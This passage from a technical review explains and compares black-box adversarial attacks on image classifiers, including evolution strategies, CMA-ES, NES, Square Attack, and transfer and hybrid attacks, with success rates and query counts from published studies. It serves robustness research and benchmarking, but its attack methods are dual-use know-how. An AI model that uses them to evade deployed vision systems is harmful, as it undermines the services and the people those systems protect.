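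The one-pixel averages cover at most about two rounds of 400 candidates, so most of the successes must have come from the random starting population or its first children. Attacks with more pixels required more searching, and their averages include harder images on which one-pixel attacks failed.

### The (1+1) evolution strategy

The simplest evolution strategy has one parent and one child per generation, hence its name. Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack*, give this version:

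1. Make a child, m + σ · u, where m is the parent, u is a list of random numbers and σ is the step size.
2. If the child is at least as good, make it the new parent and double σ.
3. Otherwise, keep the parent and multiply σ by 2^(−1/4), or about 0.84.

Each success doubles the step size σ and four failures together halve it, so σ stays level when one child in five succeeds. If fewer succeed, the steps are probably too large, and σ shrinks. This "one-fifth rule" is the main difference from a random search with fixed steps.

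The random numbers usually come from a Gaussian distribution. Meunier and colleagues got better results from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often. About 20% of its draws have an absolute value above 3, compared with 0.3% for a Gaussian. Large values help because the strongest perturbations tend to lie at the edge of the L-infinity limit.

The (1+1) strategy needs just one query per generation, but it gains very little information from a failed child, which only makes the next step slightly smaller.

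### Covariance matrix adaptation

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) also learns which directions to search. In each generation, it draws a population from a multivariate normal distribution with centre m, overall size σ and shape C. The centre then moves to a weighted average of the fittest candidates, usually about half of the population (Hansen, 2016, *The CMA Evolution Strategy*). With five parents, linearly decreasing weights would be 0.33, 0.27, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07, from the fittest down.

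The shape C, called the covariance matrix, has one entry for every pair of numbers in the candidate. At first the cloud is round. After each generation, the search updates it:

new C = (1 − c) · C + (c/b) · p pᵀ + c(1 − 1/b) · Σ wᵢ dᵢ dᵢᵀ

The first term keeps most of the old shape. In the second, p is a running record of the direction the centre has been moving. In the third, dᵢ is the step from the old centre to the i-th best candidate, divided by σ, and wᵢ is its weight. The constants c and b set how fast the shape changes and how much each term counts.

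If a successful step in two dimensions is d = (1.0, 0.9), then d dᵀ has 1.0 and 0.81 on the diagonal and 0.9 in the other two entries. Adding it to C makes the next draws more likely to raise both numbers or lower both. Over many generations, the cloud of draws stretches along the directions of successful steps.

For a bowl-shaped quadratic function, Hansen expects the best covariance matrix for sampling candidates to be the inverse of the function's matrix of second derivatives, up to a constant factor. CMA-ES would roughly approximate, from rankings alone, the inverse matrix that Newton's method calculates from derivatives. Hansen notes that experiments strongly support this, but that there is no rigorous proof.

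The covariance matrix in CMA-ES takes a lot of memory for large images. For the 268,203 values of an Inception-v3 image, it would have 72 billion entries and take up about 288 gigabytes at four bytes each. Diagonal CMA-ES uses less memory by keeping only a separate step size for each value, but it ignores correlations between values.

### Natural evolution strategies estimate a gradient

Natural evolution strategies (NES) use the random samples to estimate which direction to move the image. Ilyas and colleagues used NES in the 2018 score-based attack that needed a median of 11,550 queries on Inception-v3.

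Let F(x) be the fitness of image x. Instead of F itself, NES tries to raise its average over a small Gaussian cloud around x:

J(x) = E[F(x + σu)],

where E is the average over random draws of u, and each number in u has mean 0 and variance 1. Written as an integral over all points z in the cloud, this is

J(x) = ∫ F(z) π(z; x) dz.

Here π is the density of the cloud, which is proportional to exp(−|z − x|² / 2σ²). Moving x changes only π, because F(z) doesn't depend on where the centre is. The gradient of π with respect to x is π · (z − x)/σ². Substituting this and writing z as x + σu gives

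∇J(x) = (1/σ) · E[F(x + σu) · u].

The right-hand side needs only fitness values, which the attacker can get from queries. The attacker draws some random directions, multiplies each by the fitness it leads to, and averages the results.

This estimate is very noisy if used as it stands. If F is about 0.30 everywhere nearby and changes by only 0.001 between samples, nearly all of each term is just 0.30 times a random direction. Ilyas and colleagues therefore test each direction both ways, which cancels the constant part:

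g = (1/2nσ) · Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ.

This takes 2n queries for n directions. For a small σ, the difference in brackets is about 2σ times the slope of F along uᵢ, so each pair of queries contributes that slope times uᵢ. The random numbers in u are independent, so these contributions average to the gradient of F.

Suppose the true gradient is (3, −1) and the first direction is (1, 0.5). The slope along it is 2.5, so the pair contributes (2.5, 1.25), whose second component has the wrong sign. If the next direction is (0.4, −1.2), the slope is 2.4 and the contribution is (0.96, −2.88). The average is (1.73, −0.82), and both components have the right sign. The attack needs only the signs, because it then takes an ordinary step of projected gradient descent.

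NES is a gradient-based attack that estimates the gradient from samples. A bad sample is as useful as a good one because it shows which direction to avoid. NES discards the samples after each step, whereas GenAttack and differential evolution keep the samples and never calculate a direction for the whole image.

The (1+1) strategy and CMA-ES are harder to classify. Meunier and colleagues treat both as members of the wider NES family because each moves a distribution toward better candidates. However, both use only the candidates' fitness ranking. Replacing every fitness value with its logarithm would leave their moves unchanged but would change the NES estimate.

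### Fewer numbers to search: tiles

All these methods slow down as the number of values grows. In a linear model with N values, the alignment between an NES estimate from n pairs and the true gradient is roughly √(n/N), where 1 is perfect. With 25 pairs and 268,203 values, the alignment is about 0.01. Meunier and colleagues ruled out several other gradient-free methods, including Bayesian optimisation, because those methods need a number of starting queries proportional to the number of values.

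An attacker can instead search a smaller set of numbers and convert each candidate into a full image before the query, as GenAttack does with its low-resolution noise. In tiling, every pixel in a square tile gets the same change in each colour channel. Meunier and colleagues used 30 or 50 tiles, presumably per side since neither is a square number, which would give 2,700 or 7,500 numbers across the three colour channels. By the same rough formula, 25 pairs would then give an alignment of 0.10 or 0.06 on the tile grid.

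Tiling works because a classifier tends to respond in similar ways to neighbouring pixels. On an Inception-v3 image, a grid of 50 by 50 tiles makes each tile about six pixels wide, so it covers about 36 pixels. If the classifier responds to all of them in the same direction, changing the tile has about 36 times the effect of changing one pixel, compared with about six times if the same pixels were changed independently at random.

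Meunier and colleagues found that even a single random pattern of tiles, each set to the upper or lower limit, often fooled the network, so a search has a good chance of success before it uses any feedback from the network. The best number of tiles was the same for all three networks and every noise level they tried.

The 2019 tests on Inception-v3 used an L-infinity limit of 0.05, with up to 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries.

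| Search | Untargeted, 30 tiles per side | Untargeted, 50 | Targeted, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1+1), Cauchy | 95.2%, 466 | 97.3%, 510 | 83.2%, 9,789 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 97.2%, 533 | 98.7%, 623 | 94.0%, 6,768 |
| Full CMA-ES | 98.9%, 589 | 99.2%, 630 | 100%, 6,662 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES, limits only | 97.7%, 424 | 97.4%, 485 | 64.2%, 8,957 |

In the first three rows, finer tiles raised the success rate but required more queries. The last row restricts every tile to +0.05 or −0.05. This version had the lowest median query count in untargeted attacks (20 with the coarser tiles) but often failed in targeted attacks. Full CMA-ES was slower to compute but the most reliable. Its median of 4,692 queries in targeted attacks was less than half of GenAttack's, on the same kind of network and within the same limit.

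The fitness function also mattered. When Meunier and colleagues replaced the true class's log-probability with the margin, the success rate of the (1+1) strategy with 50 tiles per side rose from 97.3% to 98.8%, and its mean query count fell from 510 to 347.

### Three strategies on the same encoding

*Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (Qiu, Custode and Iacca, 2021) compared the (1+1) strategy, NES and CMA-ES on ImageNet. Each method searched over 3,072 numbers (a 32 by 32 grid of tiles in three colours) and could make at most 10,000 queries. The table gives success rates, with the mean number of queries for successful attacks in brackets. The limit R was 0.05 in the first three rows.

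| Attack | (1+1) | NES | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, untargeted | 80.2% (38) | 94.9% (332) | 100% (156) |
| Inception-v3, untargeted | 69.5% (114) | 86.9% (528) | 98.9% (346) |
| ResNet-50, untargeted | 70.7% (89) | 89.8% (533) | 99.9% (281) |
| ResNet-50, untargeted, R = 0.01 | 22.1% (1,008) | 35.7% (1,417) | 83.5% (1,882) |
| ResNet-50, targeted | 6.2% (4,221) | 4.2% (2,960) | 77.1% (4,142) |

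CMA-ES had the highest success rate in every test, and its lead was largest on the harder ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that its population of 25 helps it explore, but they did not test the effect of population size separately from that of the covariance matrix.

The comparison is unfair to NES because it runs NES with a population of one. With a single sample and no mirrored sample in the opposite direction, the constant part of the fitness doesn't cancel. The fitness in an untargeted attack is always positive, so unless the program subtracts a baseline, NES moves toward every sample, including those that make the attack worse. The steps still point in the right direction on average, but each one is close to random.

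The starting noise also does much to make the untargeted attacks easy. The searches start from Gaussian values with a standard deviation of 1 and clip the perturbation to 0.05, so about 96% of the values start at the limit. This is almost the same as Meunier's random tiles. On VGG-16, the median was three queries for all three methods.

The (1+1) strategy usually failed if it did not succeed quickly. Meunier's version had a 97.3% success rate on Inception-v3 two years earlier, compared with 69.5% here. Clipping may explain the difference. If the program clips only the copy it sends to the classifier, a stored value of 1.0 has to fall by more than 0.95 before the image changes. Meunier and colleagues avoided this problem by passing each value through a smooth S-shaped function. They also used Cauchy steps.

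### Consensus-based optimisation

Roith and colleagues compared NES with consensus-based optimisation (CBO), in which a population of candidates gradually gathers around a consensus point. This point is a weighted average of all the candidates, with the weight of candidate xᵢ proportional to exp(−α · loss). A larger α gives more weight to the best candidates, as a lower temperature does in GenAttack. Each candidate moves part of the way to the consensus point and then receives random noise proportional to its distance from that point, so candidates explore less as they get closer.

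In a variant called consensus hopping, all the candidates move to the consensus point c, and the search samples new ones around it with noise of fixed scale σ. This is very close to NES. For small σ, a sample at c + σu has a weight proportional to about 1 − ασ(u · g), where g is the gradient of the loss. Averaging the directions u with these weights gives about −ασg, a step downhill. Roith and colleagues proved that, with infinitely many samples and a smooth loss, both methods follow the gradient apart from an error that shrinks faster than the step size. The proof does not cover finite samples or ordinary CBO, in which each candidate keeps its own position.

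Their 2026 measurements agree with this. Each cell gives the success rate and the median number of queries for successful attacks.

| Attack | NES | Consensus hopping | CBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, targeted, ResNet50 | 100%, 1,786 | 100%, 1,837 | 100%, 310 |
| ImageNet, untargeted, Inception-v3 | 98.4%, 1,072 | 98.4%, 1,123 | 98.5%, 120 |
| ImageNet, targeted, Inception-v3 | 98.3%, 7,651 | 97.9%, 7,651 | 96.5%, 7,800 |
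| ImageNet, targeted, VGG-16 | 99.9%, 4,234 | 99.9%, 4,234 | 99.8%, 2,239 |
| ImageNet, one pixel, AlexNet | 1.7%, 52 | 1.8%, 1,225 | 15.0%, 310 |

NES and consensus hopping were nearly identical in the first four rows, while CBO often needed far fewer queries. Roith and colleagues conclude that CBO does well on easy attacks and poorly on targeted ImageNet attacks. The Inception-v3 results fit that conclusion, with CBO averaging 14,478 queries and NES 10,164, but CBO was faster on VGG-16. The researchers suggest that averaging pulls the consensus point toward the middle of the permitted range, while a targeted attack may succeed only near the edge.

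The choice of encoding can reverse which method performs better. When each candidate encoded the strengths of low-frequency waves across the image, with an L2 limit of 3, CBO succeeded in 19.6% of untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, compared with 68.7% for NES.

Gradient estimation fails most clearly in the one-pixel attack. Roith and colleagues scaled the pixel's position to run from 0 to 1, so one pixel of a 224-pixel-wide image is about 0.0045 wide. Their NES samples had a spread of only 0.001, so most would have landed on the same pixel and given no information about where to move it. CBO and differential evolution start with candidates all over the image, and their success rates on AlexNet were almost equal, at 15.0% and 15.4%.

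CBO also beat projected gradient descent, a white-box attack, in one test on an adversarially trained MNIST network. It cut the accuracy to 88.5%, compared with 89.6% for projected gradient descent, but used a million queries over five runs.

### Evolving overlapping shapes

Tiles have fixed positions, and the search chooses only their colours. In Art-Attack, Williams and Li let the search move and resize the regions too. The name comes from evolutionary art, in which a program reproduces a picture by evolving transparent shapes. Patch attacks such as IMPACT, which search for position, shape and content together, must also encode a region's geometry.

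A circle takes seven numbers: two for its centre, one for its radius, three for its colour and one for its transparency. A rectangle takes eight and a triangle ten. The program draws all the shapes over the image and then clips every pixel to within 0.05 of its original value, so the shapes stay faint.

The search is a (1+1) scheme with a single solution. In each generation, it picks one shape and changes some of its numbers, either by shifting them up or down by at most 0.5 or by replacing them with new random values. Sometimes it also changes the order in which the shapes overlap. The longer the search goes without progress, the more often it replaces numbers instead of shifting them, and after 14 failures in a row it always replaces them.

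In 2022, Williams and Li ran targeted attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images, trying all nine wrong classes for each. The ranges below cover three networks.

| Shapes | Numbers to search | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 circles | 35 | 54–59% | 1,142–1,223 |
| 5 rectangles | 40 | 75–83% | 944–1,095 |
| 5 triangles | 50 | 73–81% | 1,015–1,191 |
| 35 rectangles | 280 | 89–96% | 1,199–1,556 |
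| 35 triangles | 350 | 90–96% | 1,061–1,320 |
| 100 circles | 700 | 94–99% | 893–1,089 |

The smallest encoding, with five circles, was the least successful. It is easy to search but can't describe enough different perturbations. Using 100 circles solves this and still takes fewer than a quarter as many values as the image's 3,072. With too many triangles or rectangles, however, the success rate fell and the number of queries rose.

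Williams and Li take the strong results for circles as a sign that networks are especially vulnerable to small local patches of noise. The test doesn't isolate that effect, because they limited the circles' radius to about five pixels but set no limit on the other shapes. Five of the largest circles cover at most 44% of the image, which may also explain why attacks using so few circles did badly.

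Art-Attack outperformed GenAttack and the NES attack on all three networks, even with its worst settings, and used up to 50% fewer queries with its best settings. But Williams and Li restricted the other two attacks to a grid of 8 by 8 pixels in three colours, or 192 numbers. This coarse grid may have limited them, just as using only five circles limited Art-Attack.

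## Query costs compared with gradient-based and other black-box attacks

Before GenAttack, the best-known score-based attack was ZOO (short for "zeroth order optimization"), which Chen, Zhang and colleagues published in 2017. ZOO imitates a white-box attack by estimating the gradient of the loss L one value at a time, with a small step h up and down:

slope for value i ≈ [L(x + h · eᵢ) − L(x − h · eᵢ)] / 2h

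Here eᵢ is 1 for value i and 0 for all others. One full gradient on Inception-v3 takes two queries per value, or 536,406 queries (299 × 299 × 3 × 2). At Google Cloud's 2025 prices and rate limit, these would cost about $800 and take five hours. A white-box attacker gets the same gradient from one forward and backward pass through the network.

According to Alzantot and colleagues, ZOO estimates the slope for one value at a time and updates that value immediately, so each step takes only two queries rather than the many needed to estimate a full gradient. On large images, it also searches a coarser grid and uses more of its queries on the values that seem to matter most, but it still needs a great many steps.

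### GenAttack against ZOO and a white-box attack

In 2018, Alzantot and colleagues ran targeted attacks on the same networks using GenAttack, ZOO, and Carlini and Wagner's white-box method. The white-box method, from which ZOO takes its loss function, uses gradient descent to minimise the squared L2 norm of the perturbation plus a penalty for missing the target class. The table gives success rates and, for the black-box attacks, the median number of queries over successful attacks.

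| Dataset | L-infinity limit | Carlini-Wagner (white-box) | ZOO | GenAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.30 | 100% | 98%, 2,118,222 | 100%, 996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 100% | 93.3%, 2,064,798 | 96.5%, 804 |
| ImageNet (Inception-v3) | 0.05 | 100% | 18%, 2,611,456 | 100%, 11,081 |

GenAttack's median query count on ImageNet is about 2% of the number needed to estimate one full gradient. On MNIST, whose images have 784 values, its median is also below the 1,568 queries needed for one gradient estimate. GenAttack matched the white-box attack's success rate on two of the three datasets and failed on 3.5% of the CIFAR-10 images, where it had a limit of 100,000 queries.

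ZOO's median query count on ImageNet makes the attack look better than it was, because it covers only the 18 images out of 100 on which the attack succeeded. With only 100 images tested, the 18% success rate could easily be off by seven or eight percentage points.

The number of values in an image explains only part of ZOO's high query count. On MNIST, its median number of queries was enough to estimate about 1,350 full gradients. ZOO probably needs more queries because it also tries to make the perturbation small, while GenAttack stops at the first image that succeeds within a fixed limit. Alzantot and colleagues set that limit to match the average L-infinity size of ZOO's successful perturbations, so the results are similar in size, but the two searches are still not equivalent.

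GenAttack's lead over newer methods was much smaller. AutoZOOM estimates gradients along random directions across the whole image, rather than one value at a time as ZOO does. It can also search the compressed code of an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. In the 2018 comparison on Inception-v3, AutoZOOM needed a median of 13,099 queries, and the natural evolution strategies (NES) attack needed 14,737.

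GenAttack's leads over AutoZOOM and NES are both less certain than they look. AutoZOOM's perturbations had an L-infinity size of 0.75, or 191 brightness steps, compared with 13 for GenAttack. AutoZOOM can shrink them afterwards, but this takes more queries, so Alzantot and colleagues counted queries only up to the first success. For NES, Ilyas and colleagues had reported a median of 11,550 queries on the same network and within the same perturbation limit, which would cut GenAttack's lead from 25% to 4%. When Roith and colleagues ran NES on a coarse grid in 2026, the median was 7,651. GenAttack is therefore in the same range as the better gradient estimators of 2018, but not clearly ahead of them.

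### Bandits: reusing old gradient estimates

NES discards its samples after each step, although the gradient usually changes little between small steps. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry designed an attack that uses this regularity and the similarity of neighbouring pixels, which they called priors. The attack keeps a running estimate of the gradient on a grid of tiles, corrects the estimate slightly after each pair of queries, and moves the image along it. They called it a bandit attack, after a family of learning problems in which each trial reveals only the payoff of the chosen option.

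Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) tested the bandit attack in *Square Attack* on 1,000 ImageNet images within an L-infinity limit of 0.05. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, with at most 10,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 96.6% of images with a median of 218 queries. For targeted attacks, they used results from Meunier and colleagues, in which the bandit attack had a limit of 100,000 queries and succeeded on 92.5% of images. Its median was 18,053 queries, well above GenAttack's.

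### SimBA: one direction at a time

SimBA, which Guo, Gardner and colleagues published in 2019, draws a random direction from a fixed set of perpendicular directions and takes a step of size τ along it, without estimating a gradient. If the result is no better, it tries the opposite step. If that fails too, it leaves the image unchanged and draws another direction. Each round therefore takes one or two queries. In the version called SimBA-DCT, the directions are low-frequency waves across the image, so each step changes many pixels smoothly.

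Because the directions are perpendicular, the L2 size of the perturbation after k accepted steps is easy to calculate:

size = τ · √k

With a step of 0.03, the perturbation reaches an L2 size of 5 after about 27,800 accepted steps. However, no later step can undo an earlier one, so a poor early choice permanently uses up part of the permitted size. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw SimBA's success rate level off once its perturbations reached the limit, while the bandit attack kept improving.

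In 2019 tests with an L2 limit of 5 and at most 10,000 queries, SimBA-DCT succeeded in 64.5% of untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 and 87.3% on ResNet-50. The bandit attack succeeded in 90.2% and 93.2%, respectively.

### Square Attack: random search without a population

Square Attack overtook all of these in untargeted attacks, and it is simpler than most of them. It keeps one image and has no population, crossover or gradient estimate. The version for an L-infinity limit R works as follows:

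1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, change each colour by +R or −R at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour, set the change throughout the square to +R or −R at random.
3. Query the classifier. Keep the square if it lowers the loss, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, until the classifier gives a wrong label or the queries run out.

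The first squares cover 5% of the image, which makes them 50 pixels wide on a 224 by 224 image. The width falls to 35 pixels after 10 rounds, 25 after 50, and three after 8,000. Large squares make quick progress at first, and small ones refine the result. As in MGAAttack, every change is as large as the limit allows, except where it would push a value outside the range from 0 to 1.

Andriushchenko and colleagues give a geometric reason for using squares. The first layer of a convolutional network applies small filters to patches of the image, for example 3 by 3 pixels each. A filter responds most strongly if the attacker controls every pixel in its patch, and no shape of the same area contains more of these patches than a square. If the attacker may change 36 pixels, a 6 by 6 square contains 16 patches, a 4 by 9 rectangle 14, a 3 by 12 rectangle 10, and a 2 by 18 strip none.

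They also tested each choice separately, in untargeted attacks on ResNet-50. Every version in the table succeeded on all the images in 2019.

| Pixels changed in each round | Signs | Starting image | Mean queries | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | Separate for each pixel | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered at random | One per colour | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Separate for each pixel | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
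| Rectangle | One per colour | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the pixels saves far more queries than anything else. The stripes help mostly on easy images, since they more than halve the median number of queries but cut the mean by only a fifth. On VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images.

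The next table shows results for Square Attack and three other attacks in the 2019 comparison, all within an L-infinity limit of 0.05. SignHunter, which tries to find only the signs of the gradient, came closest to Square Attack in mean queries for untargeted attacks. The CMA-ES figures come from Meunier and colleagues. Each cell gives the success rate, then the mean and median number of queries for successful attacks.

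| Attack | Untargeted, Inception-v3 | Untargeted, ResNet-50 | Targeted, Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 96.6%; 957; 218 | 98.6%; 727; 136 | 92.5%; 25,341; 18,053 |
| SignHunter | 99.0%; 471; 95 | 99.9%; 129; 39 | 98.9%; 8,814; 5,481 |
| Full CMA-ES | 99.2%; 630; 259 | 100%; 270; 143 | 100%; 6,662; 4,692 |
| Square Attack | 99.7%; 197; 24 | 100%; 73; 11 | 100%; 4,584; 2,859 |

Square Attack's median query count for targeted attacks is about a quarter of GenAttack's on the same network and within the same limit. For these attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues had to replace the margin loss with one that uses the scores of all classes, which worked better. The margin loss depends on whichever non-target class ranks highest, and on ImageNet that class kept changing, so successive squares tended to cancel each other out.

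The method is weaker under an L2 limit, where a large change in one place leaves less room for changes to the rest of the image. In 2019 tests of targeted attacks with an L2 limit of 5, it failed on 33.5% of images, compared with 24.5% for the bandit attack and 25.5% for SimBA.

### Does a population help?

Roith and colleagues tested in 2026 whether using a population could improve on Square Attack. They first described a perturbation as 50 squares with fixed colours, and used NES and consensus-based optimisation (CBO) to search for the squares' positions and sizes. On Inception-v3, NES succeeded on 70.4% of images and CBO on 79.1%. They then ran CBO on a population of ten whole images, adding random squares to each instead of the usual noise. This raised the success rate to 98.8%, with a mean of 227 queries.

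That is slightly behind the 99.7% and 197 queries that Square Attack achieved in 2019 with a single image. CBO with random squares also needed more queries on average than Square Attack on ResNet-50 (96 against 73) and VGG-16 (40 against 31), though every attack succeeded. For this kind of attack, the choice of random change matters more than whether the search keeps a population. The one-pixel attack is an exception because a population can search many parts of the image at once.

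### When queries beat gradients

White-box attacks are usually the strongest, but not always. Researchers compare attacks on hardened networks by robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still labels correctly after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

The best white-box attack known in 2019 reduced the accuracy of Mądry's adversarially trained MNIST network to 88.13%, with an L-infinity limit of 0.30. The black-box Square Attack reduced it to 88.25%, using 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries for each image. On a second network, trained with TRADES, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 92.58%, compared with 93.33% for the best white-box attack.

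The difference was much larger when Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked Mądry's network under an L2 limit of 2.5, which it had not been trained to resist. Projected gradient descent still left 36.0% of the images correctly labelled after 100 restarts, while Square Attack left 2.4% after one run of at most 10,000 queries. Projected gradient descent had overstated the network's robustness because the network's gradients gave poor directions, a problem known as gradient masking. A search that only compares outputs doesn't depend on gradients, so black-box attacks are useful even to people who have the weights.

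### Transfer attacks

A strict transfer attack sends no queries to the target, but the attacker has to compute the perturbation on their own computer, using a surrogate model. The main danger is that the perturbation overfits to quirks of the surrogate that the target doesn't share.

Some recent methods reduce this by applying random transformations to the image before each gradient calculation, so that the perturbation has to work on many versions of it. Others attack several surrogates at once, or fine-tune one surrogate and draw many slightly different copies from it.

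*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested 30 transfer attacks and 29 query attacks in a common code base. Among the transfer attacks, SIA, which applies several transformations to each image, did best in untargeted attacks, and Bayesian Attack, which samples copies of a surrogate, did best in targeted ones. The strongest pair of methods, SIA with an ensemble of surrogates, averaged 78.5% success across the target networks in untargeted attacks. A query attack on an undefended network should succeed close to 100% of the time.

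Transfer attacks also take computing time, which most papers measure badly. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge") that researchers usually stop every method after the same number of gradient steps, often ten for untargeted attacks, whereas an attacker cares about time. In a 2023 test of targeted attacks on the network DenseNet201, SMI-FGSM looked slightly better than MIDI-FGSM after 100 steps each. But MIDI-FGSM ran nearly twice as fast and did better when both had 30 minutes per batch. With enough steps, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%.

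It is also hard to know when to stop. In these tests, success on the surrogates reached 100% almost at once, long before success on the target stopped rising. But against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, the success rate peaked after about ten steps and then fell, even though the loss on the surrogates was still improving.

### Hybrids of transfer and search

Suya and colleagues call an attack a hybrid if it both uses surrogates and queries the target. Some hybrids use the surrogate to find a starting image, as MGAAttack and QuScore do, or to identify promising directions. Others use the target's outputs to improve the surrogate.

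TREMBA trains a perturbation generator on a surrogate model, then queries the target model to search over the generator's small input code. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) collects results from earlier papers, in which TREMBA succeeded in every untargeted attack on ResNet34 with a mean of 27 queries. Its targeted attacks succeeded 99.4% of the time with a mean of 443 queries, less than a tenth of what Square Attack needed on Inception-v3.

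A hybrid of transfer and query attacks can be simple. ODS-RGF, which uses four surrogate models to choose its search directions, beat Square Attack in the paper that introduced ODS-RGF, but Square Attack had no surrogates in that comparison. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates by running a transfer attack first and then using Square Attack only on the images on which the transfer attack failed.

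| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success rate (2023) | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Yes | 100% | 117 |

If the images that failed to transfer were at least as hard to attack as the average image, at most about 5% of all the images could have needed the search. Most of the gain therefore came from the surrogates, which ODS-RGF had used poorly.

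Zheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on a larger scale. Hybrids did best among the score-based attacks they tested, with MCG first and P-RGF close behind. Square Attack was the best of the random searches. Their benchmark covers methods only up to 2023. The older figures that Mahmood and Rathbun collected suggest a different order, since P-RGF needed a mean of 388 queries on ResNet-50 even with a surrogate, about five times as many as Square Attack without one.

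All these results assume that the attacker has a good surrogate. Most tests train the surrogate and the target on the same dataset, which favours the hybrid. Suya and colleagues found almost no work on what they consider the most realistic case, an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's training data. Building a surrogate from the target's outputs may take millions of queries. DisGUIDE, one such method, used at least four million for a CIFAR-10 network. That many queries could be worthwhile for attacking thousands of images, but not for attacking one.

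### Attacks that see less than all the scores

Label-only attacks have improved too. RayS, published in 2020, needed a mean of 748 queries for untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 and succeeded on 98.9% of images. The 2.7 million queries that Ilyas and colleagues needed in 2018 were for targeted attacks, which remain difficult. In 2023, Suya and colleagues reported that the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, in a setting where attacks with access to every score almost always succeeded.

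Of the 164 attacks in the survey by Suya and colleagues, only the top-class version of NES was designed for services that return scores for just the top few classes. They adapted Square Attack to this setting, and it did much better than NES, succeeding in over 30% of targeted attacks. SignFlip, which uses only the predicted label, still beat the adapted Square Attack for most query counts. Extra information should never make an attacker worse off, so existing attacks must be failing to use much of what these services return.

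### Why figures from different papers seldom compare

Query counts differ most between targeted and untargeted attacks. In the 2019 tests on Inception-v3, Square Attack's median query count was more than 100 times higher for targeted attacks.

The size limit matters nearly as much. Reducing the L-infinity limit from 0.05 to about 0.016 (4 brightness steps) raised Square Attack's mean from 197 queries to 1,013 on Inception-v3 and from 31 to 424 on VGG-16. Some papers set no limit. Mahmood and Rathbun give the example of ZO-ADMM, whose success rate includes any image that fools the network, however large the change. It seems to beat Square Attack on Inception-v3 because it almost never fails, but Square Attack had to stay within an L2 size of 5.

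They propose that every paper state which of three conditions an attack must meet to count as a success: causing a wrong label, staying within a query limit, and staying within a size limit. The rule is sensible, but their own reporting contains errors. They list Square Attack as having no query limit, although its ImageNet tests stopped at 10,000 queries. They also give ZO-ADMM a success rate of 100% in the text and 98% in a table.

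Leaving failed attacks out of the average query count can reverse the ranking of two methods. In Roith's 2026 test of low-frequency perturbations on Inception-v3, CBO averaged 1,175 queries and NES 3,418 over successful attacks, but CBO failed on four out of five images. With failed attacks included, CBO averaged 8,243 queries and NES 5,443.

A fairer method is to compare attacks only on images where all of them succeed. Andriushchenko and colleagues did this for untargeted attacks under the L2 limit in 2019. On Inception-v3, Square Attack needed a mean of 352 queries on these images, and SimBA needed 647. When each attack was averaged over all its own successes, Square Attack's mean was higher, at 1,100 against 651, because it also succeeded on many hard images where SimBA failed.

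The ranking of attacks can also depend on whether query counts are compared by mean or median. In the 2019 comparison, a version of diagonal CMA-ES that used only the extreme values had a lower median than Square Attack on Inception-v3 (20 queries against 24) but a mean more than twice as high (424 against 197). A few hard images can dominate the mean while having little effect on the median.

Even the same attack on the same network can give different results when different researchers run it. The paper that introduced SimBA-DCT reported 97.8% success on Inception-v3 with a mean of 1,283 queries. When Roith and colleagues reran the published code in 2026, they got 86.9% success with a mean of 2,112 queries, and the perturbations were about 50% larger. They suspect that their set-up differed from the original, possibly in the set of images used.

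In another case, a bug in the released code for the bandit attack made it choose test images without first scaling them as the network expected, so it ran on the wrong images. After Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed this, the failure rate on VGG-16 was 2.0%, compared with 8.4% in the original paper. A comparison that used the published figure would therefore overstate the attack's failure rate by a factor of about four.

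Chance is a smaller problem if the test set is large enough. Ten runs of Square Attack on 1,000 images gave mean query counts within a few queries of each other. Zheng and colleagues drew five different sets of 1,000 ImageNet images and found that a set of this size was varied enough to give reliable results. The choice of network is harder to correct for. In their tests, newer designs such as ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T resisted query attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, so the low query counts on older networks probably understate how many queries an attack on a modern one would need.

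## Why textures change a classifier's answer

The attacks described so far start from noise, stripes or random shapes and use queries to find which changes work. An attacker can save queries by starting from patterns that the classifier already associates with a class. Many of these patterns are textures. Texture here means the statistics of local patterns in an image, regardless of where each pattern is.

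### Measuring texture with a Gram matrix

In a convolutional network, the responses of one filter at every position in the image form a feature map. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a texture by how strongly the filters in a layer respond together. For filters i and j, they calculate

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ · Fⱼₖ,

where Fᵢₖ is the response of filter i at position k, and the sum runs over all positions. The results for every pair of filters make up the layer's Gram matrix.

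Suppose a layer has one filter that responds to stripes and one that responds to orange, and the image has four positions.

| Image | Stripes | Orange | Stripes × stripes | Orange × orange | Stripes × orange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 3, 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
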